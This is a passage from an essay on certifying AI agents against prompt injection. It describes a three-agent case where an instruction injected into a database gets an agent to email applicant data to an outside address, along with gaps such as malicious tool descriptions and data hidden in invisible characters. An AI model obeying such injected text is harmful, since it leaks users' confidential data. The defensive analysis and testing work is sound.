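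The same study found a serious gap in CaMeL's protection when one agent passes a request to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary, including the injected instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it added the email to its program.

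Each agent had followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that the guarantee fails in general when such agents can pass tool results to one another as instructions. A laboratory could therefore certify all three agents accurately and still leave the customer with an insecure system, as happened with the PIN terminals and their cards.

The proposed repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter enforces the separation. In a second test, with 949 attack runs per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the repair. The repair reduced task completion on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points. The attacks were fixed, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the proof is better evidence for the design than the zero success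 rate.

Other gaps remain even with a single agent:

- **Tool descriptions:** The planning model treats them as trusted, so a malicious description could still change the plan.
- **Content:** An injected email can corrupt the summary that Julie receives, for example by changing a supplier's account number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that it could also hide confidential data in a reply by using characters that people can't see.
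- **Recipients:** If the program takes an address from an email, the attacker may be able to choose it. A data policy can block this, but someone has to write the policy, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would rarely make a mail and calendar assistant less useful, because outside text should seldom decide what the assistant does. However, people do make requests that let outside text decide, as in LayerX's calendar demonstration. An agent with a fixed plan would have to ask the user what "take care of it" meant, which is safer but leaves the user with work they hoped to hand over.

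Simpler limits may interfere less with ordinary work. Shaw tested GPT-5.6 Terra with software that offered it only the tools a request seemed to need. Only one of 43 attacks had succeeded without a defence, and this limit stopped it with little effect on ordinary work. Having a second model review every tool call did not improve security, and 11.5 percent of ordinary tasks failed with that defence in place. One successful attack is too few to rank the defences, but the results show why a certificate should report usefulness as well as security.

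### A draft certificate for the office assistant

The certificate below combines these proposals on one page. The product and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Product | Office Assistant 1.0, issued 10 January 2028; the attached file lists fingerprints of the model, system prompt, harness and tool descriptions |
| Tools | Mail and company file search, both from the vendor |
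| Permissions | Reads what the employee may read; sends mail only inside the company, after the employee approves each message |
| Certified limit | The harness refuses mail to outside addresses, whatever the model requests. The laboratory inspected the code and tried 400 forbidden calls; the harness refused all of them |
| Channels tested | Incoming mail, attachments and shared files |
| Attacker effort | Two experts for 20 working days, with an attack-writing model, full knowledge of the defences and a view of every tool call |
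| Result: data leaves the company | No successes in 3,000 adaptive attempts; 95% upper bound 0.1% for attacks like these |
| Result: false payment details in a summary | First success after 212 attempts. The best message then worked in 45 of 300 runs on new tasks: 15%, with a 95% interval of 11–19% |
| Usefulness | Completed 164 of 200 ordinary tasks with all defences on |
| Scoring | Software checked that each attack reached the model, and checked the recipient and content of each message. The laboratory keeps a record of every run |
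| Exclusions | Web browsing, other suppliers' tools, stored memory, other agents, dishonest employees |
| Payment | The vendor paid; the laboratory chose the attacks |
| Expiry | Measured results: 10 April 2028, or any change to a listed item. Certified limit: 10 January 2029, or any change to the harness or permissions |

The two expiry rules matter most when the vendor replaces the model on 1 February. The measured results expire that day, but the limit on outside mail remains certified because it never depended on the model. When the customer connects a browser on 6 March, the fingerprint file no longer matches. The limit on mail still holds, but the administrator can see that the certificate doesn't cover the new route out through the browser.

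The scoring line guards against the errors Shaw found in the audited benchmark. Shaw's own software saves each tool call with its details and result so that someone else can check the score.

No vendor would voluntarily publish the line about false payment details. Vendors would publish the 0.1 percent figure and omit the 15 percent figure unless the scheme fixed the items in advance and required a result for each.

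### Cost, secrecy and unread certificates

Certification under the draft would be expensive to maintain. If one round of testing cost $50,000, quarterly testing would cost $200,000 a year, and each new model would add another round. A small vendor could hardly afford that, let alone an AAL-1 audit. Certified limits reduce the cost because they need retesting less often. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but note that greater danger may justify spending the savings on more testing.

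Vendors will object to publishing so much. APACS told Drimer and colleagues that it knew of no "widely recognised and credible" evaluation method that made reports public, although Common Criteria requires publication. The case for secrecy is stronger for agents, since anyone can reuse a working injection message. But a certificate can give the number of attempts and the results without printing the messages. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A supplier who has lost money through a falsified summary might also need an expert to see the records.

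A more basic difficulty is that nobody can list everything a language model might do. Patel explains that Common Criteria tests work through lists, such as the encryption methods a device offers, and that a learned component has no such list. Khlaaf (2023) instead proposes, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defining the conditions in which a system is meant to work, an approach taken from automated driving. The draft certificate does this for the office assistant by specifying its tools, permissions and exclusions. These limits make the evaluation manageable, but a hostile email arrives under normal conditions. For that threat, it is easier to list the effects the harness must prevent than the sentences that might cause them.

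Even a good one-page certificate may go unread. Patel doubts that purchasing departments would use the extra information. Software could partly make up for this by, for example, switching off outgoing mail whenever the assistant leaves its certified configuration. Customers would notice that immediately, but some would demand an override.

Another proposal is to pay outsiders to read certificates closely. For equipment the public is forced to rely on, Drimer and colleagues suggested a mandatory reward of $10,000 for each vulnerability found in a product evaluated at EAL3, and $100,000 at EAL4. The bodies that license the laboratories would pay, so they would lose money when a laboratory tested carelessly. For an agent, the reward should go only to someone who disproves the certificate, for instance by getting confidential text out of the company while the agent is in its certified configuration.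 Otherwise the scheme would keep paying for the false summaries that had already been disclosed. A reward of $100,000 would have been more than twice the cost of Roche's equipment for EUCLEAK, but it probably would not have covered the two years of work.
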